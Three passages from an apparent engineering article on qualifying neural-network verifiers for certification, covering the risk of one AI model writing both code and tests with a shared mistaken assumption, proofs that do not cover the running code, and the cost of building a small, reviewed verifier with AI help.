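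A large test suite is not enough to show that a verifier is correct, particularly if one model wrote both the program and the tests. If the model wrongly assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width, it could put that error in both the code and the expected results, and every test would pass. The expected results need to come from an independent source, such as a counterexample deliberately trained into a network or a certificate from another verifier. Proofs can also fail to cover the code that runs. Ny's proofs about its ReLU bounds apply to a separate copy of the formulas, and its developer is still working on connecting them to the code that produces the verdicts.

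If code is this easy to produce, a company that needs TQL-4 could have an AI model write a new verifier instead of trying to qualify an undocumented one. The verifier would be limited to fully connected ReLU networks, with the requirements written first, each test linked to a requirement, and a named engineer reviewing each change as it is made. The team would then have records from the first day. The review would be slow, but it would cover a few thousand lines instead of the roughly 20,000 in α,β-CROWN.

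Cheaper writing might also let a vendor recover the cost of a kit in a small market. If the illustrative kit cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, two customers could share it for $50,000 each. The vendor would still have to answer an authority's questions about the frozen version 20 years later, and an AI coding tool does not make that easier.
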